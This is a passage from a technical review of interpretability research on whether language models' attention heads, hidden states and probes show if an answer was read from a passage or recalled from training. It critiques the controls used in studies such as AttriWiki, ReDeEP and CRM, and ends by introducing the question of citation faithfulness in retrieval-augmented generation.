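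The researchers then patched in activations from corrupted prompts and recorded how far the answer's probability fell. For answers from the context, patching about ten heads lowered the average probability to below 0.05. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and relied more consistently on MLPs. The circuits for the two kinds of answer shared few of their most important components.

Basu and colleagues could also switch a model from one circuit to the other. When they increased certain heads' attention to the replaced token on the memory prompts, the model followed the context on 92% of questions. When they instead set the most important MLPs of the memory circuit to their average output, the model followed the context on 68%.

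This is good evidence that reading and recalling use different components, at least when only one of them can produce the answer. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since a passage containing a dash is very different from one containing a plausible city. Neither set of prompts includes a case like the Uganda prompt, in which both circuits could be active.

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar division with a different method. They traced each answer's score backwards through the layers and split it among the heads that had contributed. They did this for false answers taken from a passage and for correct answers given without one. They then compared how much each head contributed in the two cases. They call the 100 heads that most favoured the passage answers in-context heads, and the 100 at the other extreme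 parametric heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall (the share of the expected answer that appears in the output) by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by the original retrieval score. Heads selected on one dataset also mattered on another. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage to read, and made it slightly more likely to follow a false passage.

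Some in-context heads, mostly in the middle layers, process the question or instruction, while retrieval heads in later layers fetch the answer. Kahardipraja and colleagues then trained a probe on the retrieval heads to track whether an answer came from the context and where in the context it was. They describe the results as promising but preliminary. Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses this information.

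### Attention to a passage that didn't supply the answer

Basu and colleagues turned one head of the context circuit into an attribution method, AttnAttrib. They chose a head whose attention was sharply concentrated on the answer in the passage. For each token of an answer, AttnAttrib finds the sentence where this head's attention peaks, then returns the sentences with the highest peaks. The method needs no extra runs of the model. On several question-answering datasets, it identified the right passage more often than text similarity, gradients or asking the model to name its source.

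The "right" passage in these tests is the one annotators marked as containing the answer, so the tests mostly measure support. For longer answers, Basu and colleagues also measured influence with the top-k log-probability drop, and AttnAttrib beat the other methods on that measure too.

AttnAttrib fails when the model answers from memory, because the head still attends strongly to the place where the answer would be. If the passage has a dash where "Seattle" should be and the model answers "Seattle" anyway, AttnAttrib returns the sentence with the dash, which neither supports the answer nor supplied it. The head seems to locate the context's answer to the question whether or not the model uses it. Basu and colleagues used this by adding the sentences AttnAttrib found to the prompt, which improved accuracy by up to 9%.

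A head can attend to a word and make it less likely to be the output. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Most of the strong heads that favored "Google" attended to "Google", as expected for copying. But the two heads that most favored "Apple", the answer learned in training, also attended mainly to "Google". They lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple".

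Ortu and colleagues confirmed this by disabling both heads and, separately, by increasing their attention to the false word. Disabling them lowered the share of remembered answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention by five raised the share to about 50%, so more attention to "Google" from these heads made "Google" a less likely answer.

If GPT-2 answers "Apple", a method that adds up attention could identify the sentence about Google as the source, even though that sentence contradicts the answer and deleting it would make "Apple" more likely. A score like LOCOS avoids this mistake because the heads attending to that sentence write little in the direction of "Apple". However, it also misses that these heads suppress the competing answer. AT2 could learn to give such heads less weight, but its coefficients are fixed, while a head's role can vary between prompts.

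In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and found the same suppression in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. They also found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts the model recalled correctly, but GPT-2 correctly recalled 5,179 of the 10,000. More than half of the prompts were about cars or electronics, where the product name often reveals the company, as in "Honda Aviator". Outside a few such topics, boosting the two heads usually wasn't enough to make the remembered answer more likely than the one in the prompt.

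The prompt's wording affected the answer as much as the heads did. Rephrasing the repeated sentence as a question raised GPT-2's share of remembered answers from 5% to 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found no small group of heads with comparable control over the answer. Boosting the two heads that most promoted the remembered answer, or disabling the one that most promoted the false statement, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%.

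GPT-2's suppressing heads may not have close equivalents in newer models. The more general gap between what a model attends to and what it uses to answer doesn't depend on those heads, since Basu and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B kept attending to the answer in the context while answering from memory.

### From a location to a record

When an answer comes from the context, attention weights can show that a head read it from document A and not from an identical document B. The weights need careful interpretation, though, because later layers mix information from different tokens. If B comes after A, other heads may already have copied information from A into the hidden states in B. Attention to B would then show only the last step in how the information reached the head.

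An observer can see a head's attention weights, but the head adds only the resulting mix of information to the hidden state. If documents A and B use the same words, the head may add nearly the same vector whichever document it attends to, so later layers would receive the answer without a usable record of its source. Or the vector may carry some information about the source, such as the topic of the surrounding text or the answer's position in the prompt. Masking heads can't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes the answer along with any information about its source.

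Lin and colleagues come closest to testing for a record of where an answer came from. They trained probes to predict, from the last layer's hidden state, which heads were copying. The probes did well on all five models, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 (1 is perfect). But identifying the active heads doesn't identify the passage they copied from. The probes may also have relied partly on the token that the model was about to write. The last hidden state determines that token, and a head counts as copying only if it attends to it. If some heads tend to copy names and others tend to copy common words, the token would help a probe predict which heads were active.

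Even if the last layer's output did record where an answer came from, that record could not inform a citation written a sentence later. When a model writes later tokens, the attention heads in each layer read the hidden states that entered that layer at earlier positions. No layer reads the last layer's output, so the model uses it only to choose the next token. To inform a later citation, a record would have to be present in an earlier layer and identify the passage as well as the answer.

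## Do hidden states show which passage supplied an answer?

When a language model answers a question about a document, it often copies phrases word for word and joins them with words of its own. In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) proposed that models have an "inherent awareness" of where the copied phrases came from, and that hidden states probably hold this information. They argued that a model that mixes copied text with its own must distinguish the two internally.

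Their method compares hidden states within a single run of the model:

1. Put the document, the question and the answer in one prompt, run the model on it, and save every token's hidden state at one layer.
2. Compare each answer token with every document token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If any document token is similar enough, count the answer token as copied.
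3. To locate a copied phrase, average the hidden states of its tokens and compare the result with the averages for short stretches of the document. The most similar stretch is the predicted source.

The tests used two datasets. In QuoteSum, people wrote answers by combining quotations from about three passages. Verifiability-Granular has answers from commercial search engines, with about 69 passages per question. The table shows how often each method picked the passage that the dataset lists as the source of a phrase.

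| Method | QuoteSum | Verifiability-Granular |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden states of Llama-7B | 87.5% | 77.3% |
| Asking GPT-4 for the passage | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| MonoT5, a neural ranking model | 89.2% | 67.4% |
| BM25, a word-matching formula | 75.7% | 68.2% |

Four people who tried Verifiability-Granular averaged 92.0%. The results for step 2, finding the copied words, are less informative. Using hidden states gave an F1 score of 0.84 on Verifiability-Granular, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4, but the best setting for that dataset amounted to marking every token as copied.

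### Similar words or a record of origin?

In these tests, people or search engines wrote the answers, and Llama-7B only read them. Its hidden states can't show which passage the writer copied from, but they can show which passage a phrase resembles, or perhaps which one Llama-7B would have looked up itself. So the accuracy figures show that hidden states are good for finding matching text, which is closer to identifying the passage that supports an answer than the one that influenced it.

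Much of the match comes from the words themselves. The larger models scored highest at layer 0, before any attention head has run, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. Phukan and colleagues left this layer out of the results in the table. When the same phrase occurs in several passages, matching words doesn't help, and early layers did worse than a random choice among the occurrences. Middle and later layers did better, so their hidden states must contain some information about the context of each phrase.

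The hidden states of an answer could resemble those of a passage simply because the surrounding words are similar. Suppose one document says "Ines was born in 1990", another says "The bridge opened in 1990", and the model answers that Ines was born in 1990. The hidden state of the year in the answer will resemble that of the year in the first document because both follow a mention of Ines's birth. This would happen even if the model had recalled the year from training.

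The design of *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one of the attribution methods that Trinh and colleagues tested, supports this reading. The method represents each token by a vector for the text that comes before it. For an answer token, that text is the question and the answer so far, without the documents, so the vector can't record which document a model read. Yet Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on the same two datasets.

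Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) also retested hidden-state matching in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. With Llama 2 7B, their accuracies were at least ten points below those Phukan and colleagues reported on both datasets. They always used the middle layer, whereas Phukan and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, which may explain part of the drop. Their own method uses attention weights, and when a closed model or a person wrote the answer, they recommend using an open model's attention weights instead. This is reasonable for finding evidence, but those attention weights come from a model that did not produce the answer.

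To test whether hidden states record which passage supplied an answer, researchers would need two documents containing the same sentence and a model known to have copied from one of them. None of these three studies included such a test.

### Reading the position of the needed passage

Another approach is to train a probe to predict where the relevant passage is. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. In the first, the prompt lists 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to give the partner of one identifier. In the second, the prompt contains 30 documents, only one of which answers the question.

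They placed the needed pair or document at 11 evenly spaced positions and collected 110,000 prompts. They then trained a linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the item's position. The needed item appeared equally often at each position, so the probe couldn't infer the position from the answer itself. Guessing would be right 9% of the time.

For the identifiers, at least one layer's probe was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong answer or responded that the key wasn't in the prompt. For the documents, the best probe was less accurate, but it was still more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell", and they also found it in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

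The comparison favors the probe, which only has to choose among 11 positions, while the model has to write out a long random identifier or a correct answer. With 100 pairs, the positions were also about ten pairs apart, so approximate information about position would be enough for the probe.

A more important limit is that the probe predicts the position of the passage that fits the question. When the model answers wrongly, that passage usually didn't supply the answer, but a perfect probe would still predict its position. To test for source tracking, researchers would have to label each prompt by the passage the model used, including when a distracting passage led to a wrong answer.

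Lu and colleagues also found that the model answered more accurately when the passage was in a position that the probe could identify at an earlier layer, possibly because finding a passage late leaves too few layers to use it. But some positions may make a passage harder both to find and to use, and Lu and colleagues didn't change any hidden states to test which explanation is right.

Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, compared transformers with state-space models, which have no attention heads and instead keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text. They placed one relevant document at each of ten positions. The transformer's accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the document at the start than in the middle. Two state-space models of similar size had no such advantage (−0.1 and −1.8 points). In both families, a probe could predict from the hidden states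 whether the document was near an edge or in the middle better than a probe trained on shuffled labels could. Models can therefore hold similar information about position but behave differently. Behera and colleagues say that their probe doesn't show that the models use this information.

### Attending to the evidence and still getting the answer wrong

Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, found a similar gap using attention weights. They measured how much attention each sentence received as the model produced the first token of its answer, averaged over all heads in the second half of the layers. Sentences containing the evidence got much more attention per token than other sentences, whether the answer was right or wrong.

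They measured how well this average separates evidence from other sentences using AUROC, the chance that a random evidence sentence ranks above a random other one. It was between 0.85 and 0.93 on three datasets, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on TriviaQA, where many sentences contain a correct answer and count as evidence. Liu and colleagues say the score is lower there because the model typically attends to the evidence for just one answer. If so, attention may sometimes show which of several suitable passages a model used, though they didn't test this.

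SelfElicit uses these scores to improve the answer. It puts markers around every sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one, tells the model that the marked sentences are important, and asks the question again. In one example, the model was asked which city the cricketer Walter Giffen's home suburb belongs to. It first answered "Norwood", the suburb. After SelfElicit marked the sentence "Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide", the model answered "Adelaide".

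On HotpotQA, marking sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of exactly correct answers from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the entire context raised it only to 60.7%, so the choice of sentences matters. Having the model quote the evidence first and then marking those quotes raised it to 66.3% but took about six times as long.

So the attention weights contained useful information that the model hadn't fully used in its first answer. But as with AT2, a separate program read the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the model itself could use them to name its source.

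Training can narrow the gap between having the evidence and using it. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports that after training on synthetic tasks built around linked pieces of evidence, models had near-perfect retrieval from 20 documents, regardless of where the right one appeared. With other training data, accuracy fell to about 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for Qwen2.5-7B when the right document came late. The models trained on *LongCrafter*'s tasks also attended more to the evidence.

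### How a model ties a fact to its holder

The best evidence that models use information about position comes from patching experiments on binding, the way a model links a fact to the person or thing it belongs to. If a prompt says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, the model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Connecting a claim with the document it came from is a similar problem, although these experiments used people and boxes rather than documents.

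In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models use abstract tags called binding IDs. In a text where Ann has the pie and Pete has the jam, the hidden states for "Ann" and "pie" would both contain one tag, and those for "Pete" and "jam" another. To answer a question about Ann, the model would retrieve the item with the same tag. When the researchers swapped the hidden states of two such items, the model still paired each item with its original holder, so the pairing depended on the tags and not on the items' positions in the text.

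Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B follows such a tag. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first.

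The result depended on which layer's state was copied. After layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the copied state already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the copied state must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. Prakash and colleagues call this kind of reference a pointer. Changing the pointer changes what the model looks up, so the model does use it.

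With longer lists, position alone isn't enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with up to 20 groups of linked items and found three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer says which group to look in. A lexical pointer contains the word in the question, so that "Ann" leads to whatever is bound to Ann. A reflexive pointer leads directly to the answer's own token. They combined the three in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

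$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three pointers select, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to the model's behavior. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The last two terms each favor exactly one group.

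In Gemma-2-2B, this formula matched the model's predictions with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only an exact position. The positional pointer worked well for the first and last groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior and often led to a neighboring group. Probes also confused middle positions with each other. These results are compatible with the near-perfect probes of Lu and colleagues, whose positions were about ten pairs apart. But if a model relied on the positional pointer alone to cite a source, it might name the document next to the right one.

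Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts in which the bindings change. Objects start in seven boxes, objects are then added, removed or moved, and the model has to identify what one box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, four groups of attention heads work in sequence. The first links an object's position to its box, the next two pass that position to the last token, and the fourth retrieves the object.

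Tang and colleagues trained probes on the last token's hidden state. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The model seems to gather the information the question calls for rather than keep a full list of where each object is. If this also holds for documents, a model wouldn't have a stored record of which document contained what, and would have to look up each source as needed.

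In the same study, probes could read information that the model didn't use. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and the box number. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the jar. The model therefore relies on a record of the removal that is tied to the object but not to its box, which leads to predictable mistakes. When a prompt put a hat in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

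### Does the binding survive once the model has the answer?

The pointer stops controlling the answer within one layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a reflexive pointer to "cod" into a prompt that didn't mention cod. When they did this at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod", because the prompt contained nothing for the pointer to lead to. When they did it one layer later, the model answered "cod", because the copied state now contained the word itself.

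These experiments don't show that the model erases the pointer. Once the answer is in the hidden state, a leftover pointer would have no further effect on that answer, so patching couldn't detect it. Lu and colleagues' probes suggest that some information about location remains. Probe accuracy stayed near perfect through the later layers for documents at the start or end of the prompt, but for documents in the middle it peaked and then fell.

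The pointer may not need to last that long for the model to cite the source later, because the model can still draw on earlier layers at the position where it produced the answer. In Llama-3-70B, heads in roughly layers 34 to 52 could read the pointer there, even if that position's later layers contain only the answer. The pointer could therefore remain usable for at least as long as the answer stays in the context. The binding experiments don't test whether any head reads it when the model writes a citation.

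Probes and attention scores can locate the relevant passage, and patching shows that models use a pointer to fetch the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a model's account of its own sources. The account must depend on which cue the model used, not merely on the answer the cue produced. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model two documents that state the same fact and switching the pointer from one to the other. The answer should stay the same, and they would check whether the citation switches.

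## Do hidden states show whether an answer was read or remembered?

A model might internally record only whether it read an answer in the context or recalled it from training, without recording which passage the answer came from.

To train a probe for this, researchers need answers whose source they already know. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) got their labels from the conflict test. For example, they told a model that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan and then asked for his citizenship. They labeled the answer as read if it was "Japan" and as remembered if it matched the answer the model had given without the false statement. They discarded all other answers.

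Linear probes were trained on some types of fact and tested on others. The best probe was right 87% of the time, against 50% by chance. It used activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the end of the question, just before the answer. A probe at the first token of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, because that token comes before the false claim.

These labels depend only on which of two answers the model gave, so a probe could match them by predicting which one the model will give. The probes beat chance at the word "Japan" in the false statement, before the question had appeared, which suggests that this happens. They must have detected something that made one answer more likely, perhaps how strongly the model had learned the original fact.

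Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, took their labels from hallucinations, which here means statements that the retrieved documents contradict or don't support. They computed two scores for each answer:

- The external context score belongs to one attention head. It takes the 10% of context tokens that the head attends to most, averages their final hidden states, and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the token being written.
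- The parametric knowledge score belongs to one layer. It measures how much the layer's MLP changes the model's prediction of the next token.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on accurate answers than on hallucinated ones. MLPs in the later layers had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated answers. A weighted difference between the two scores detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.82 on three Llama models (0.5 is chance). The best competing methods scored 0.71 to 0.81.

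ReDeEP's labels record whether the document supports the answer, so a fact the model recalled counts as accurate if the document also states it, just as if the model had read it there. The scores are also only a rough measure of where an answer came from, because an MLP can change a prediction without adding a stored fact. *TPA* argues against splitting answers between context and memory alone, and instead divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question and the answer so far.

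### Forcing a model to read or to recall

In both of these studies, the model could use either source, and the researchers inferred afterwards which one it had used. Boer and colleagues tried to make only one source available. Their dataset, AttriWiki, comes from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and they built it separately for each model:

1. Pick up to three names from a passage, leaving out any that resemble the page's title.
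2. Test whether the model can produce each name without seeing it. One test is a plain question, one is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember the name and Bob supplies it, and one is the passage cut off just before the name. A single success makes the name "known".
3. If the name is known, rewrite the passage without it, so that the model has to recall it. If the name is unknown, leave it in and remove a different one, so that the model has to read it.
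4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and let the model complete it.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Step 3 removes a name from every passage, so signs of editing don't reveal the label.

Boer and colleagues saved the hidden states at two positions, the first token of the model's answer and the last token of the name. Their main probe learns how much weight to give each layer:

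$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell \qquad\qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. The vector $w$ and the number $b$ define a linear classifier, and $\sigma$ converts its output into $p$, the probability that the model recalled the answer. The probe's parameters $\alpha$, $w$ and $b$ are trained together. Boer and colleagues tested the probe on articles that weren't in its training data.

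The linear probe's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name and 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised macro-F1 by about 0.01.

A probe that used only the last layer did worse, scoring about 0.84 on the first token. The layer-weighted probe relied most on layers 14 to 21, in models with 28 or 32 layers. Those layers are early enough that the model could use the information when it later writes a citation.

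Without retraining, the same probes correctly classified 94% to 99.7% of answers on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset that includes a passage with each question, and 97% to 99.9% on WebQuestions, a question-answering dataset without passages. But each dataset contains only one class. Every SQuAD answer in this test counts as read, because Boer and colleagues had filtered out the questions the models could already answer, and every WebQuestions answer counts as recalled. A classifier that checked only whether the prompt contained a passage would therefore classify every answer in both datasets correctly.

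### What else could the probe detect?

Boer and colleagues checked whether the labels could be predicted from the wording of the passages. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. Passages for unknown names had more phrases like "born in" and "towns", while those for known names had more general words like "countries". This bias is real but far too weak to explain a score of 0.96.

However, these classifiers were given the passage but not the model's answer. AttriWiki's passages include the name when the model had to read it, and were rewritten to remove it when the model had to recall it. Searching the passage for the answer would therefore identify the source correctly in nearly every example. Attention heads can also do this kind of matching, so the probe might detect only that a name has appeared before.

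Three further tests address this. The table compares them with the two datasets above and shows what three simple rules would look for.

| Test | Is there a passage? | Does it contain the answer's words? | Does it answer the question? | Probe's usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, fact unknown | yes | yes | yes | read (94% to 99.7%) |
| WebQuestions | no | no | no | remembered (97% to 99.9%) |
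| Known fact, unrelated passage | yes | no | no | remembered (92%) |
| Unrelated passage with the answer planted in it | yes | yes | no | remembered (72.4%) |
| Known fact, its own passage | yes | yes | yes | read (87.1%) |

The third row rules out a probe that detects only whether a passage is present. The fourth shows that the answer's words affect a probe's output but don't fully determine it. Putting those words in an unrelated passage lowered the linear probe's accuracy to 0.724 on Llama-3.1-8B. The small neural network's accuracy fell to 0.541, close to chance, although it had done slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki. It had apparently learned to detect repeated names.

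The fourth row also has a problem with its labels. Boer and colleagues used random passages without checking that they were irrelevant. Even an irrelevant passage can make a name more probable by mentioning it, in which case the passage did influence the answer.

In the last row, the model could have used either source. Boer and colleagues conclude that models mostly take the answer from the context when both are available. But no independent measurement shows which source the models used, so the 87.1% figure, which comes from the probe's own classifications, can't confirm that the probe is accurate. The figure does rule out the possibility that the probe detects only whether the model knows a fact, because the models knew all the facts in this row.

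A probe that detects whether the prompt supports an answer could explain every row of the table, even if it couldn't detect whether the model used that support. The attention head that Basu and colleagues used for attribution kept attending to the place where the answer would be even when the model answered from memory. A probe could pick up the same kind of signal whether or not the model used the passage.

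One result suggests that the probe's classification depends partly on how the model handled the prompt, not only on the prompt itself. When a passage contained a fact the model didn't know, the model was about 30% more likely to be wrong if the probe classed its answer as remembered. When the model knew the fact and the passage was unrelated, the model was up to about 70% more likely to be wrong if the probe classed its answer as read. The probe could be detecting which source the model used, or only whether the model recognized the answer in the passage.

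Familiarity is another possible confound. In AttriWiki, the model always knows the names it recalls and never knows the names it reads, so the probe could learn to separate famous names from obscure ones. Familiarity is roughly constant across the third and fifth rows of the table, since both use facts the model knows. The probe classed 8% of the answers as read when the passage was unrelated and 87.1% when it was the right one, so familiarity can't be the main signal.

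With the right passage, the probe classed at least 94% of answers as read when the models didn't know the fact, compared with 87.1% when they did. The models may have recalled some of the facts they knew, or the probe may tend to class answers as remembered whenever a name is familiar. The tests can't separate these two explanations.

### Comparing runs with and without the document

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare hidden states from two runs of the same model, one with a document in the prompt and one without. They call the method Computational Reality Monitoring, or CRM, after research on how people tell perceived events from imagined ones. The idea is that adding a document the model saw in training should change its hidden states differently from adding a new one. For each layer, they compute

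$$\text{LTS}_\ell = (h^{c}_\ell - h^{0}_\ell) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $h^{c}_\ell$ is the last token's hidden state with the document, and $h^{0}_\ell$ is its hidden state without the document. The shifts between these two states vary most along the direction $v_\ell$, which is estimated from 100 examples. The result is a single number for how far the document moved the hidden state along that direction. A linear classifier then uses the numbers from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

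On 250 Wikipedia passages, CRM had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60. CRM also used a few measures of how the document changed the model's output, but removing them made almost no difference.

Yu and colleagues state that CRM detects whether a model saw a document in training, not which source it used for a particular answer. A model may take its answer from the document in front of it even if it saw that document in training. It may also answer from memory when the document is new, if it learned the same fact elsewhere. CRM also needs both runs, and a model writing an answer has only one of them, so even a perfect CRM score would be available to researchers but not to the model.

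There is also reason to doubt that CRM detects exposure. The Wikipedia passages come from WikiMIA, a dataset that treats older articles as seen in training and newer ones as unseen. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a simple classifier can separate the two groups by counting words, without a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older passages while misclassifying 5% of the newer ones. Checking only the dates mentioned in a passage identified 52.3% of the older ones.

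Yu and colleagues tested CRM on a second dataset, BookMIA, which contains passages from books in a known training collection and passages from other books. CRM had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, but Das and colleagues had reached 0.91 by counting words.

Two of the controls in *The Attribution Blind Spot* don't rule out the possibility that the classifier is detecting the age of the text. When Yu and colleagues matched old and new passages by topic, the AUC changed by less than 0.06, but passages on the same topic can still differ in their dates and vocabulary. Shuffling the labels brought the AUC down to 0.50, which shows that the classifier wasn't just memorizing examples, but the AUC would also fall to 0.50 if the classifier were detecting age.

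The labels may also be wrong. Yu and colleagues date the newer passages to after February 2018, while Das and colleagues give January 2023. The models in the study came out in 2024, so some of them had probably trained on many of the passages labeled unseen.

CRM failed on a third dataset, MIMIR, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in MIMIR, saying that its seen and unseen texts come from different collections. But *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MIMIR, took the unseen texts from the test portion of the Pile, the same collection that supplied the training texts. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), random shuffling before the split avoids a large difference between the seen and unseen texts.

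A difference between collections would also normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. The more natural reading is that CRM did well on the datasets where the texts themselves differ and failed on MIMIR, where they mostly don't. But MIMIR isn't a fair test either, because its labels apply to models trained on the Pile, and Yu and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which may have seen both groups.

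*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a cleaner design, which compares texts that a partly trained model has already processed with texts it will process later. Because the training order is random, the two groups have no systematic differences. Word-based classifiers scored 0.49 to 0.51 on these texts. Six published methods for detecting training data scored within 0.01 of that range on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. This design would show whether CRM's signal remains when the texts are comparable.

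Yu and colleagues also added noise to the hidden states and found that CRM's accuracy fell, sharply in some layers. They describe this as causal evidence, but CRM is a classifier that reads those same hidden states, so the test doesn't show that the language model uses the information.

### Probes that work without the context

A simple check on any probe of this kind is to leave out the context. Magata and Shimomura did this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* for probes that separate grounded answers from hallucinated ones. In these experiments, researchers record the model's hidden states while it processes a finished answer, not while it generates one. Magata and Shimomura compared three inputs: the answer alone, the question with the answer, and the question, context and answer together.

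On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the full input had an AUPRC of 0.97. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive examples in the data. A probe given only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full-input probe's gain over that baseline. If half the examples were positive, guessing would score 0.50 and the answer-only probe about 0.88.

So most of what looked like a test of grounding could be done without the document. The small remaining gap suggests that the context did add something. When Gemini-2.5-flash wrote the wrong answers, the answer alone did almost as well as the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answer alone did much worse. Controls with shuffled labels and scrambled answers suggested that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from an error in the setup.

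In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found the same problem more widely. They tested 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets, four of which supply the answer in the prompt. On one of those four, HaluEval, a text-similarity score with no access to the model had an AUC of 0.98. Their own probe had an AUC of 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

On RAGTruth, the main dataset in the ReDeEP study, most methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. SAPLMA, an older linear probe, scored 0.46 on Llama-3.3-70B, but Sun and colleagues had measured 0.70 to 0.80 on smaller Llama models. These results differ so much that it is hard to generalize from either.

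Detectors can also rely on cues in the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that some succeed by recognizing the kinds of questions that models tend to get wrong, a shortcut that fails on other datasets.

AttriWiki avoids part of this problem because the models write their own answers. But the best scores come from the last token of the name, where the hidden state also reflects which name it is. Giving the model the names without a passage would show how much of the 0.96 depends on distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

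### Which controls would make a source probe convincing?

A source probe first has to beat classifiers that see only text. These should include one that sees only the question, one that sees only the answer, and one that sees the full prompt and the answer, and can therefore check whether the answer appears in the passage. On AttriWiki, no probe can clearly beat that last classifier, because the answer's presence in the passage defines the label. The test therefore needs prompts where the answer's presence in the passage doesn't determine whether the model read or remembered it.

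Each fact should also appear under both labels, "read" and "remembered". Researchers could make up 200 facts about fictional people and train two copies of a model, each on a different half. Each copy would then recall the facts it had learned and read the others in a passage. To keep the people equally familiar, both copies would also learn unrelated facts about all of them. Trinh and colleagues have shown that further training can control what a model knows.

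A third control would use passages that contain an answer the model doesn't use. The conflict prompts of Tighidet and colleagues provide these whenever the model gives its original answer instead of the passage's. A probe trained on AttriWiki should classify the model's answers in these cases as remembered. If it classifies them as read, it is detecting that the passage contains an answer, whether or not the model used it.

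The hardest case is when the passage and memory agree, as in the Uganda prompt. The researchers could test it by keeping the text the same and disabling the attention heads that copy from the passage. The model would still answer "Kampala", but from memory, and the passage would still support the answer. A probe that tracks the source should switch from "read" to "remembered".

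## Do the citations a model writes point to what it used?

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search for documents, add them to the model's context and have the model cite them by number as it answers. A reader can open a cited document to check whether the cited passage supports the claim, which is called citation correctness. But the reader can't tell this way whether the model used that passage to produce the claim, which is called citation faithfulness.

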